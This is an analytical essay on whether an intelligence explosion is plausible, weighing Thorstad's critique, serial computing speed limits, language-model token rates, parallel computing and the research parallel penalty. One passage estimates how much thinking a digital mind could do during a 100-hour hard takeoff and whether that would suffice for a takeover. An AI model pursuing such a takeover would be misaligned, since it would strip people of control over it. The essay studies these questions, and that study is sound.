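Whether progress in chess looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. In the chess rating system, every 400 points of advantage multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady climb in rating is exponential growth in those odds. Thorstad reasonably invites defenders of a Singularity to supply a better measure of intelligence, but his own measures don't show that intelligence itself has grown only linearly.

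The reasons also overlap. Thorstad uses the slowing of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as evidence both that ideas are running out and that growth is meeting physical limits. If a sceptic's prior for explosive growth is low because such growth usually meets bottlenecks and runs short of ideas, lowering the probability again for those reasons counts them twice. Thorstad does not put a number on his prior, so it is hard to tell how much of his case depends on it.

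Thorstad then argues that the two leading defences are too weak to meet the burden. Chalmers's defence relied on the example of Turing. Thorstad replies that this is a single moment early in the history of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He adds that many people of the time were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design a computer, so greater intelligence does not always bring a greater ability to design intelligent systems.

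The other defence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which uses the formula

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power means the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by quality, and recalcitrance means the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If the system does its own design work, and optimization power grows in proportion to its intelligence *I* while recalcitrance stays constant, *I* increases at a rate proportional to itself, so growth is exponential. Bostrom obtained hyperbolic growth by letting recalcitrance fall as 1/*I*, which makes the rate proportional to *I*². To support this assumption, he supposed that roughly constant human effort had been doubling the capacity of AI systems every 18 months. Thorstad objects that the effort was far from constant, since the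 research needed for each doubling of chip capacity grew eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. He also denies that a chip with twice as many transistors makes a system twice as intelligent.

These replies remove support for an explosion without providing evidence against one. If Bostrom's argument had led someone to raise their probability of an explosion, Thorstad gives them a reason to return it to its earlier value. Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the 2022 working paper of the same title, but "undersupported" in the published abstract. The second word better describes what his criticisms of Chalmers and Bostrom establish.

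### Replies to Thorstad

A defender can accept that ideas become harder to find and still expect an explosion, because the number of researchers may grow faster than the difficulty. Suppose every doubling of AI capability takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, but also doubles the amount of research that AI systems do in a year. Each doubling then takes 1.5/2, or three-quarters, as long as the previous one. If the first takes a year, the next two take nine months and just under seven months, and infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the one before, it takes 50% longer, and progress slows down. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns. He argues that even a mild decline would become very large when compounded over many cycles, but the growth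 in the number of researchers also compounds.

Defenders may also dispute the low prior. Some economic models fit hyperbolic growth to the whole of human history, and on that view it would not be extraordinary for the pattern to continue. Thorstad's population example answers part of this well, because it shows that a pattern can hold for a very long time and then end. It is less effective against the idea that the pattern ended for lack of additional minds, which AI would supply.

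The most direct published reply is *Rebooting the singularity*, by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought. They distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety but faces much less compelling objections. They also defend the strong version, using evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, an undated abstract, concedes more to the critics. It describes the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable, but says self-improvement could credibly change AI capabilities in a short time, in ways that matter for safety.

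More futures fit a weaker hypothesis, so it deserves a higher starting probability, but fewer observations count against it. If defenders moved to a weaker version each time a trend fell short, Wallace's complaint would be justified. They can avoid this by stating in advance how much progress, over how many months, their version requires.

Kirk-Giannini posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter challenged its assumption that doubling computing power doubles the number of useful AI researchers. The commenter pointed to OpenAI results in which accuracy rose only linearly as computing power rose exponentially, and argued that identical copies bring no new ideas or training. Kirk-Giannini answered that copies would work on many tasks at once, so accuracy on a single task was the wrong comparison. He imagined duplicating a talented engineer called Ava, and argued that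 the copies could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that hired ordinary engineers would have to accept weaker candidates as the best ones ran out. The commenter agreed that a couple of extra Avas might increase output roughly in proportion, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots.

This disagreement directly affects the 0.3 in the example above, which is the probability that copies would prove almost useless if no rapid transition is coming. The commenter would presumably put it higher than Kirk-Giannini would. Neither offered a measurement of how much the hundredth Ava adds, but AI companies could measure this by giving the same research programme to one copy of a system, then ten, then a hundred, and comparing the results.

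## Has serial computing speed stopped growing, and would that slow a digital mind?

Wallace wrote in 2011 that computers had stopped gaining serial speed some years earlier. He was nearly right about clock speeds, which have less than doubled since 2003. But single cores have kept getting faster, because designers found ways to do more in each clock cycle. How much the slowdown counts against a Singularity depends on whether the argument for one assumes that computers will keep getting faster or only that they are already fast compared with brains.

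### The speed explosion

The speed explosion needs computers that keep getting faster. Chalmers supposes that processing speed doubles every two years, and that AI of human level then takes over the design of processors. The argument runs as follows:

1. The machines work for two years and design a processor that is twice as fast.
2. They move onto it and now think twice as fast.
3. The next doubling takes another two years of their own working time, which is only one year by the calendar.
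4. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three, and so on.

The calendar times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. After ten doublings, the machines would run 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and the series would end about a day and a half later. Yudkowsky gave the argument in a few lines in 1996, measuring time in "subjective years", meaning years of work as the machines experience them. Chalmers accepted that physics rules out infinite speed but thought the argument gave some reason to expect speeds far beyond the human level within a short time.

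Serial speed matters in step 2. If the new processor has twice as many cores and each is no faster than before, the machines can do more work at once, but a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last takes just as long. The next doubling then takes less calendar time only to the extent that the design work can be done in parallel.

The argument also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If that amount were five years instead of two, the series would add up to ten years and the explosion would still happen. As in the replies to Thorstad, growing difficulty prevents the explosion only if each doubling takes at least twice as much work as the one before. Slow growth in serial speed is therefore weaker evidence against a speed explosion than growth that keeps getting slower.

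Sotala mentioned another obstacle, the time needed to build the computers. Suppose construction takes six months per generation, however fast the designers think. Ten doublings would then take about nine years instead of four, and after that speed would double roughly every six months. Speed would no longer become infinite at a particular date, but a thousandfold gain every five years would still be drastic.

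Chalmers credits the speed explosion to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, whose equations describe something rather different. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let *c* be the size of the computer science community, with the human community counted as 1. He let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys and *R* the rate of spending on machine researchers. Then

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*.

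The first equation means that the community grows as people buy more machines. The second means that computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set *A* so that the human community alone would double computing power per dollar every four years. More researchers make machines cheaper, which adds more researchers, so *c* becomes infinite at a finite date. If each year's spending, at the starting price, would buy machines equivalent to a tenth of the human community, that date is about 11 years away. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that date, but he thought hundredfold growth in those years was very likely.

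This model doesn't require any single machine to think faster. If a dollar buys twice as many processors of the same speed, *x* still doubles. A plateau in serial speed therefore counts against Yudkowsky's version but hardly against Solomonoff's, which depends on falling costs and on large numbers of researchers being useful.

Members of the Extropians' mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of advanced technology, objected to Yudkowsky's version at once. The economist Robin Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, wrote that "Computer power does not equal smartness" and asked for a more detailed argument about the doublings. Eugene Leitl (1996), in a reply under the same title, denied that computing power was still doubling every two years and complained that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data, was hardly rising. His claim about processors was premature,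 since clock speeds rose for most of another decade, but his point about memory has become important for language models. According to Chalmers, Yudkowsky's article predicted a Singularity by 2021. Yudkowsky later marked the article "obsolete" and did not endorse its argument from hardware trends in later work.

Chalmers also combined the two explosions, with each generation of machines twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent. Progress in this version is rapid mainly because speed keeps doubling. A hundredfold gain in capability takes 49 generations, which fit into four years if the first takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. If speed stays constant and every generation takes two years, they take 98 years, unless the more intelligent machines also need less time for each design.

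### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Intel's 4004, the first single-chip microprocessor, ran at up to 740 kilohertz in 1971. Clock speeds then rose by about 25% a year until they reached 3 gigahertz, according to *45-year CPU evolution* (2018). Growth was faster in the middle of this period. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) compares an Intel chip of 1986 with one of 2003 and finds that clock speed rose 200-fold and performance 1,000-fold. The remaining factor of five came mainly from doing more work in each clock cycle.

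After that, clock speeds nearly stopped rising. In 2017 almost all processors still ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz, and the one exception in *45-year CPU evolution* was a water-cooled IBM processor at 5.2 gigahertz. Desktop chips from AMD and Intel reach 5.7 gigahertz, the highest figure in Tom's Hardware's *Apple's 18-core M5 Max beats 96-core Ryzen Threadripper Pro 9995WX in Geekbench* (2026). If clock speeds had kept rising by 25% a year from 3 gigahertz in 2003, they would now be about 500 gigahertz.

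The cause was heat. A transistor uses energy each time it switches, and the power this takes is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × clock speed,

where capacitance is a measure of how much charge the transistor must move. In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard worked out how to shrink transistors without making chips hotter. Suppose that every dimension is halved. Under Dennard's rule the capacitance and the voltage also halve, and the clock speed can double. Each transistor then uses ½ × ¼ × 2 = ¼ of the power. Four times as many fit into the same area, so the heat from each square centimetre stays the same. For about three decades this made chips faster, denser and no harder to cool, at least in theory.

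Dennard's rule depends on voltage falling in step with transistor size. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) notes that the rule left out the threshold voltage, which a transistor needs to switch on, and leakage current, which flows even when the transistor is off and grows as engineers lower the threshold. Voltage therefore could not keep falling. If it stays constant while the transistor's dimensions halve, each transistor uses the same power as before (½ × 1 × 2 = 1), and the heat from each square centimetre quadruples.

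In practice, voltage fell more slowly than Dennard's rule requires. *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018) gives a fall of about 15% with each generation of chips, compared with the rule's 30% or so. At that rate, a chip whose clock speed rose by the full amount under the rule would give off nearly 50% more heat per square centimetre with each generation, and almost seven times as much after five. Intel cancelled two processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004, and Dennard scaling had broken down by about 2006.

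The plateau came partly from a change in design. Before 2004, engineers raised clock speeds faster than transistors improved by splitting each instruction into more, smaller stages, from two in an Intel chip of the 1980s to more than thirty in a late Pentium 4. This used a great deal of power, and later chips went back to fewer stages that each do more. Transistors kept getting faster while clock speed stayed flat.

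Customers willing to pay for cooling, such as IBM's, could still buy processors with somewhat faster clocks. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) described further increases in clock speed as economically questionable, which is a weaker claim than calling them impossible. Spreading the work over more cores offered better value. Two cores at half the clock speed and 80% of the voltage can do the same total work as one core for 64% of the power, if the work can be divided between them. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) gives this saving as a reason for using slower parallel cores.

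### What growth remains

Clock speed alone is a poor guide to how fast a processor works. In the late 1990s, a 200-megahertz MIPS chip performed about as well as a 400-megahertz Alpha because the MIPS chip did more in each tick. A better measure is single-thread performance, which is how quickly one core gets through one stream of instructions. It grew by more than 50% a year until about 2004, after which the National Research Council saw "a new era of modest improvement". *Trends in Processor Architecture* gives the rates as 52% a year from 1986 to 2003 and about 22% after that. At those rates, performance doubled about every 20 months in the first period and every three and a half years in the second.

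Recent phone chips show slower growth than that. The table uses figures from Tom's Hardware's *Apple's A20 Pro shatters Geekbench 7 single-core record*. Geekbench is a program that times a computer on a set of ordinary tasks.

| Apple chip | Top clock speed (GHz) | Single-thread score | Score per GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| A16 Bionic | 3.46 | 2,405 | 695 |
| A17 Pro | 3.77 | 2,641 | 701 |
| A18 Pro | 4.0 | 3,082 | 771 |
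| A19 Pro | 4.26 | 3,249 | 763 |
| A20 Pro | 4.93 | 4,006 | 813 |

The score rose by 67% over four generations, or nearly 14% per generation. The latest score comes from an early submission that may not match the finished product, and without it the average is between 10% and 11%. Apple releases about one generation a year, so at these rates the score would double in five to seven years. About two-thirds of the gain came from faster clocks. That growth may not last, since these phones are catching up with desktop machines, whose own gains have already slowed.

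On the desktop, the best single-core results now come from chips with lower clock speeds. In the March 2026 comparison by Tom's Hardware, Apple's M5 Max at 4.6 gigahertz scored 26% higher than AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X3D at up to 5.7 gigahertz, so it did over 50% more work per clock cycle. But it beat Apple's previous model by only 7%. Leaked tests of unreleased chips from AMD (Killian, 2026, *10-Core AMD Zen 6 CPU Crushes Single-Core Test On Geekbench*) and Intel (TechSpot, 2026, *Intel's leaked 28-core Nova Lake CPU beats the Core Ultra 9 285K*) suggest that Apple's rivals will also improve.

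These scores probably overstate the growth in serial speed. A core does more per tick largely by finding independent instructions and running them at the same time, which doesn't speed up a chain in which each step depends on the one before. Better compilers, which translate code into instructions, have also raised some scores without any hardware change.

Even so, Wallace's claim was too strong, since growth of 22% a year multiplies single-thread performance about twentyfold in fifteen years. A sceptic can fairly say that a doubling now takes several times as long as it did in the 1990s, even though the industry has spent more on research. That pattern would weaken a speed explosion. To show that each doubling needs twice as much work as the last, a sceptic would need careful figures on research effort.

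### Neurons, clock ticks and tokens

Even if serial computing speed has stopped growing, processors are still much faster than neurons. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* quotes Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which compares neurons, firing at most about 200 times a second, with a 2 gigahertz processor, which is ten million times as fast. Bostrom adds that anything a brain does in under a second can use little more than a hundred sequential steps, and that many useful algorithms are hard to run in parallel.

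Benjamin Kuipers, in *What about the Singularity?*, illustrated this comparison with a story. His laboratory builds a human-level AI one Friday around noon, and everyone leaves to celebrate without shutting down the computers. He put electronic speeds at six to eight orders of magnitude above the brain's. At a million times the brain's speed, the low end of that range, three days of celebration would give the machine about 8,000 years to think. The story doesn't depend on further growth in computing speed, so the plateau is no objection to it.

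A computer's clock ticks much faster than a neuron fires, but a mind running on the computer wouldn't necessarily have the same speed advantage over a person, because many neurons fire during each of the brain's steps and the computer has to do the work of all of them. If the brain performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, as Wallace estimates, a machine that also performed 10¹⁸ would run a copy of that brain at ordinary human speed, whatever its clock speed. In his 1993 essay, Vinge mentioned an artificial mind on weak hardware that would be "literally slow", though he thought this far-fetched. He expected the software to be harder to develop than the hardware, so that the first self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

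Language models let us replace this guess with a measurement. A model calculates in layers, often between several dozen and a little over a hundred, and each token has to pass through them in order before the next token can start. At 100 layers and 100 tokens a second, the model completes 10,000 layers a second. A graphics processor with a 2-gigahertz clock ticks 200,000 times during each layer, so clock speed is evidently not what limits the model's speed.

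A processor generating text for one user spends most of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory. Suppose a model uses 70 billion parameters for every token and stores each in one byte. A processor that reads 3.5 trillion bytes a second needs a fiftieth of a second to read them all, so it can produce at most 50 tokens a second for one user. Doubling the memory speed would double this limit, but a faster clock would not raise it. Leitl complained about this memory bottleneck in 1996.

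Engineers have several ways to reduce the time spent reading a model's parameters. They can divide the parameters among many processors, each of which reads only its own share, or build models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A small model can also predict the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. Some companies make chips that keep the parameters in very fast memory beside the arithmetic units. Services on graphics processors typically deliver tens to a few hundred tokens a second to each user, and specialised chips can exceed a thousand. Cost also affects these speeds, because one reading of the parameters can serve many users at once, and a company that gives each user faster answers usually serves fewer users per processor.

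A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so 100 tokens a second is about 75 words a second. People speak at roughly 2.5 words a second, so the model is about 30 times as fast as speech. On a chip that produces 1,000 tokens a second, it would be 300 times as fast, which is still far below ten million times.

Comparing word rates can misjudge the speed of thought, however, because people can think without words. A person can see that a chair won't fit through a door without putting the reasoning into words, and an experienced doctor may recognise an illness at a glance. A language model may write thousands of words of working before it answers a question that an expert finds easy. If it needs 30 times as many words as a person would need to say aloud, its advantage at 100 tokens a second disappears. The comparison can also understate the model's speed, since the calculation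 behind one token may draw on more facts than a person could recall in an hour.

A better comparison would be how long a model and a person take to finish the same task to the same standard. That includes time spent waiting for a program to run or an experiment to end, which faster thinking cannot shorten. Small differences in speed still matter over long periods. Sotala calculated that a mind with a 10% speed advantage gains more than an extra month each year, and he expected this to decide a contest between otherwise equal minds.

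### Is there a deep limit?

Sotala would accept a plateau as a refutation only if it reflected a deep physical limit. On Wallace's figures, a brain uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. That is about 700 times the thermodynamic minimum if each operation erases ten bits, or 7,000 times if it erases one, so there is still room to improve on the brain's efficiency before reaching that limit.

Computer chips use far more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor widely used for AI, performs around 10¹⁵ simple operations a second on 700 watts. Each operation therefore uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, more than 200 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. Even if every operation erased a hundred bits, the chip would be using over two million times as much energy as thermodynamics requires. Clock speeds stopped rising for reasons unrelated to this limit.

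The limit also applies to energy, not speed as such. A machine can work faster by erasing less information, or by using more power if the heat can be removed. The speed of light restricts serial speed more directly. At 5.7 gigahertz, light travels about five centimetres during one tick, and at 500 gigahertz it would travel 0.6 millimetres. A signal could not cross an ordinary chip in that time, so any chain of steps that had to fetch data from the other side would spend many ticks waiting. Engineers could shorten the distances by making cores smaller or stacking memory on top of them, but each gain gets harder as there is less room left for the parts.

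On this evidence, the plateau is a limit of silicon transistors at a price customers will pay. Solomonoff pointed out that earlier progress had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and that confidence in undiscovered ones was only "a faith based on performance of the past". In the two decades since Dennard scaling ended, no new technology has returned clock speeds to their earlier rate of growth. This doesn't prove that no such technology exists, but it should lower our estimate of how easy it would be to find one.

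### The fast-thinking dog

Even unlimited speed might not make a mind much more intelligent. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh adapted Vinge's remark about a dog's mind running at very high speed, arguing that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker: "Sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems." Walsh added that human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and doubted that a faster processor could replace them.

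This is a good answer to anyone who extrapolates clock speeds and concludes that intelligence will eventually appear. But when Hanson made a similar objection in 1996, another subscriber to the list replied that the speed explosion argument already assumes computers with roughly human intelligence, and that from then on "advances in speed alone" would be enough. A dog would not learn chess in a thousand years, but people with ordinary human brains went from the first transistor to today's processors in less than 80 years. At 30 times human speed, the same amount of thinking would take under three years.

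Thinking took up only part of those 80 years, though. Engineers also had to build factories, make test chips and find out what was wrong with them. Walsh's point about experience is strongest for this kind of work. A digital mind could practise programming or mathematics as fast as it could run, because a computer can check the results quickly. But to learn how a new material ages, it would have to wait for the material to age. Without a good enough simulation, a mind that thought a thousand times faster would spend most of its time waiting for such results.

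Speed also can't give a mind ideas it is unable to have, so if some advances need a better mind than any human one, machines that are merely faster than people will never make them. Nobody knows which advances those are. Walsh expected AI to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, and argued only that this would not lead to runaway exponential growth in its intelligence.

### Which versions the plateau counts against

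The plateau counts most against Yudkowsky's form of the speed explosion, which needs serial speed to keep doubling. A very large industry has worked on clock speed for two decades without doubling it. Machines with the ability of human engineers would face the same problem. They might overcome it by working in large numbers, but the explosion would then depend on parallel work, at least at the beginning. Faster memory and specialised chips could still make language models several times faster without higher clock speeds. An increase from 100 tokens a second to 1,000 is a little over three doublings, which would shorten the design cycle considerably before progress reached some other limit.

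The plateau in serial speed removes one source of acceleration from the kind of intelligence explosion Good described, but it leaves the main mechanism intact, because better designers can produce better designers at any clock speed. It also has almost no bearing on whether superhuman machines are possible.

Whether a digital mind could take over rapidly depends on how much thinking it can do in the time available. Vinge's hard takeoff lasts perhaps 100 hours. At ten million times human speed, a digital mind would have more than 100,000 years of thought in that time. At 30 times human speed, it would have 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work for a person. Current speeds would be enough if a takeover needed only a plan that a capable person could work out in a year, but a language model at those speeds could not do centuries of new research alone in 100 hours.

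## Can parallel power take the place of serial speed?

Clock speeds have risen little since 2003, but manufacturers have kept adding cores to their chips and AI companies have kept buying more chips. A digital mind will therefore probably get most of its extra computing power as parallel power. According to Sotala's list, this would be no advantage if a mind with as much parallel power as a human had no use for more. Wallace agreed that more is always useful, so the remaining dispute is over how much parallel power a mind needs to match a given gain in speed, and whether some gains in speed have no parallel equivalent.

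Sotala suggested that a mind could use parallel power as a kind of larger working memory, following more trains of thought at once and weighing more considerations before a decision. He cited studies in which brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among people and across species. Neurons in a large brain fire no faster than those in a small one, so this is some evidence that parallel power makes a mind more intelligent, as well as able to do more at once. But large and small brains differ in other ways too, and the correlation doesn't show how much parallel power would replace a given amount of serial speed.

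### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave the standard argument for pessimism in 1967. If a fraction *f* of a program's work can run in parallel, then *n* processors finish it faster than one processor by a factor of

1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

Suppose a job takes one processor 100 hours, and 95 of those hours are work that can run in parallel, so *f* = 0.95. With a thousand processors, the parallel work takes less than six minutes, but the other five hours take as long as before. The whole job takes about 5.1 hours, which is 19.6 times as fast. The first ten processors make it 6.9 times as fast, and the next 990 add less than another factor of three. Even a million processors couldn't shorten the five hours of work that can't be split, so the speed-up can never pass 20. A single processor a thousand times as fast would finish the whole job in six minutes.

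John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on larger problems, and that mainly the parallel part of the work grows. A weather forecaster with a bigger machine, for example, divides the atmosphere into smaller cells. Suppose a machine with a thousand processors spends 5% of its time on serial work and 95% on parallel work. A single processor would take about 950 times as long to do the same job (0.05 + 0.95 × 1,000).

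Both calculations are correct. Amdahl calculated how soon a fixed job could finish, while Gustafson calculated how much work a machine could do in a fixed time. Serial work is only about 0.005% of Gustafson's larger job, and for that fraction Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 950. A digital mind that has to finish one particular design, with each test depending on the last, faces Amdahl's problem. A laboratory that wants to make as many discoveries as possible this year faces a problem closer to Gustafson's.

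Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applied Amdahl's law to science as a whole. If AI made 40% of the work of science 90 times as fast, science would advance only about 65% faster, and infinitely fast AI would raise that gain only to 67%. He called the analysis simplistic. The 40% is an illustration, and the result depends almost entirely on it. If AI made 99% of the work 90 times as fast, science would advance about 48 times as fast.

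### Dividing up the training of a model

Developers of large language models already depend heavily on parallel power, because training one of these models on a single processor would take thousands of years. They divide the work in four main ways:

- In data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model. Each group processes a different share of the batch, and they then combine their results to adjust the parameters.
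- In tensor parallelism, several chips share the calculations within a single layer.
- In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers and pass their results along, like workers on an assembly line.
- In expert parallelism, a model contains many specialised parts, of which each token uses only a few, and different chips hold different parts.

Two kinds of step in training must still happen in order. Each layer needs the output of the layer before it, and each batch starts from the parameters produced by the previous batch. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, worked out how much these steps limit the size of a training run. Testing this directly would take millions of chips, so they built a theoretical model and simulated it.

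Developers can reduce the number of steps by putting more text into each batch, up to a point. The model learns from an estimate of which adjustments would improve its predictions, and a larger batch makes the estimate less noisy. Once it is accurate enough, more text adds little. In an approximation that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, a batch of *b* tokens achieves

1/(1 + *b*₀/*b*)

of the greatest improvement that one step could bring, where *b*₀ is called the critical batch size. A batch of one-ninth of the critical size achieves 10% of that improvement, a batch of the critical size achieves 50%, and a batch of nine times the critical size achieves 90%. The first ninefold increase therefore brings five times as much progress per step, but the next brings only 1.8 times as much.

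The other obstacle is latency, the minimum delay in each calculation or message, however small. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a model with 100 blocks of two layers. Each batch of training text goes forward through all 200 layers and then back, which takes 400 consecutive steps. If each step takes at least nine microseconds, a batch takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, and three months is enough for about two billion batches. At four million tokens per batch, and with the usual rule of about 20 tokens of training text for each parameter, the largest possible run in that time is about 2 × 10³¹ arithmetic operations, no matter how many chips are added.

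Efficiency falls much earlier, because chips spend more of their time moving data. For Nvidia's H100 chips, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that this decline starts at around 2 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly a hundred times the largest training run of 2024. They expected developers to reach that size in about three years, because training runs were growing 4.2-fold a year. Beyond that size, adding chips still helps, but the work done typically grows only as the number of chips to the power of two-thirds or three-quarters. Ten times as many chips then do about five times as much work.

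Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress that these limits are uncertain by a factor of ten or a hundred. The limits depend on how the critical batch size grows. The main estimate assumes slow growth, but if it grows as quickly as the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its own models, efficient runs could reach 3 × 10³³ operations. Models with fewer, wider layers would also raise the limits. Money might run out sooner, since a run of 10³⁰ operations would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

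For an intelligence explosion, training time matters as much as the size of the run. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's equations, the limits on run size shrink with the square of the training time, because less time allows fewer batches and therefore a smaller model. Vinge's hard takeoff lasts perhaps 100 hours, about 1/22 of three months. In that time, the largest efficient run on the same chips would be around 4 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the largest run of 2024, and the largest possible run of any kind would be about 4 × 10²⁸. This is evidence against a hard takeoff that requires training several large models from scratch, one after another, but it is much weaker evidence against one that relies on better software around an existing model or on small adjustments to its parameters.

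### One long chain of reasoning or many attempts

A trained model can also use extra computing power to answer a question. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) defines sequential scaling as computation in which later calculations depend on earlier ones, as in a long chain of reasoning. In parallel scaling, the model makes independent attempts, and a program or person then chooses among them.

Independent attempts work well when a right answer is easy to recognise. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, ten attempts have a 40% chance of at least one success, and a hundred have a 99.4% chance. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), by Bradley Brown and colleagues, was an influential early demonstration. A model solved 15.9% of a set of real software problems with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts at each and automatic tests to pick out the successes. Repeated sampling has since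 become the most common form of test-time scaling, according to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026).

When there is no reliable way to test answers, people often take the one that comes up most often across many attempts. This voting removes random errors, but not an error that is more common than the right answer. If 30% of attempts give the right answer and 40% give the same wrong one, more attempts make the wrong answer more certain to win.

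*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports an experiment on whether voting among many answers can replace a chain of reasoning. Gemma3 12B, a small open model from Google, carried out a long series of simple steps over many turns without writing out any reasoning. The experimenters drew enough answers at each turn to match the token count of a written chain of reasoning and kept the majority answer. Voting improved the results only marginally. The model still did worse than a larger model that also answered without reasoning, and the gain was much smaller than the gain from letting Gemma3 12B reason.

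If the errors had been independent, voting should have done much better. A model that gets 99% of steps right completes 500 steps without a mistake less than 1% of the time. If a majority of three independent attempts decided each step, the model would complete all 500 correctly about 86% of the time. The small gain in the experiment therefore suggests that the attempts were mostly making the same mistakes. The experiment used a small model on one kind of task, so it does not show how many parallel attempts would generally be needed to replace serial steps. But it is a clear case where parallel attempts could not replace serial steps using the same number of tokens.

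*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* contrasts this result with mathematics and common-sense questions, where repeated sampling competes well with longer reasoning. In those tests, each attempt usually contains its own chain of reasoning. The model uses parallel power to repeat a chain that is already long enough, and only a few attempts need to be good.

*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) presents evidence that seems to favour parallel attempts. It covers methods in which a model answers a question, then answers again after seeing its first answer and perhaps a criticism of it. According to the paper, earlier research had not shown that this produces better answers than independent attempts for ordinary models without extra training, and it often brought no benefit. The paper attributes this to the model's tendency to settle on an answer and repeat it. This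 does not contradict the Gemma3 experiment, because answering again is different from doing the next step of a calculation. Someone halfway through adding up a column of figures needs to continue, but may do better to start afresh after reaching a wrong total.

Longer reasoning also has diminishing returns. In *Continually self-improving AI*, researchers stopped a model from ending its reasoning and added the word "Wait" up to six times. Performance rose with the extra reasoning, and kept rising to some extent beyond the model's usual length. But *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that more reasoning could make answers worse on questions that depend mainly on knowledge. A model that never learned the date of a treaty is unlikely to work it out by thinking for longer. Extra serial speed would also help little with such questions,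 so parallel power should be compared with what serial speed would actually achieve.

Many systems now combine serial and parallel reasoning. In *ParaThinker* (2025), a model follows several lines of reasoning at once and then summarises them, partly to avoid the delay of a single long chain. At 100 tokens a second, one chain of 8,000 tokens takes 80 seconds, while eight chains of 1,000 tokens run in parallel take 10 seconds, plus the time to combine them. Whether the result is as good depends on whether the problem needs a chain longer than 1,000 tokens.

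Sampling many answers in parallel can also make training more serial. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* considers how to divide a budget between training a model and sampling from it many times, and finds that it is best to overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more text than usual. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph point out that an overtrained model needs more batches in a row and has smaller layers to divide among chips. Training may therefore take longer for a developer that uses parallel sampling to save time on answers.

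### The parallel penalty in research

An intelligence explosion depends on research, which combines reasoning, calculation and experiments. Economists often describe the value of extra researchers with one number, the parallel penalty λ. If *n* times as many researchers work at once, they produce *n*^λ times as much progress. There is no penalty when λ is 1, but when it is lower, each extra researcher adds less than the last, because some researchers repeat one another's work and others wait for results. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

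At λ = 0.5, ten times as many copies of an AI researcher produce 3.2 times the output. A researcher running ten times as fast produces ten times the output if experiments and everything else it needs also run ten times as fast, because it can still learn from each result before starting on the next idea. The last column of the table gives the conversion rate between copies and speed.

| λ | Output of 10 copies | Output of 1,000 copies | Copies needed to match tenfold speed |
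|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 4 | 100,000 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 16 | 316 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 32 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 63 | 46 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses λ = 0.6. In its example, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. The computing power for experiments stays fixed, which reduces the benefit of the extra thinking. In the model, the extra copies make software progress 2.8 times as fast and the extra speed makes it 5.5 times as fast, or about 15 times together. Parallel power helps, but the same factor of 30 has about twice the effect when applied to speed. It would take about 290 copies of each researcher to match the gain from thinking 30 times as fast.

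The value of λ is very uncertain. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined estimates from earlier economic studies and found an average of about 0.2. It also found some evidence of publication bias, meaning that journals had been more likely to publish some results than others. Estimates were higher in studies that measured research by labour, which is the closest equivalent to copies of an AI researcher. Because these studies concern human research in general, the average is a reason not to assume a mild penalty, but a poor guide to how well copies of a language model would divide up their work.

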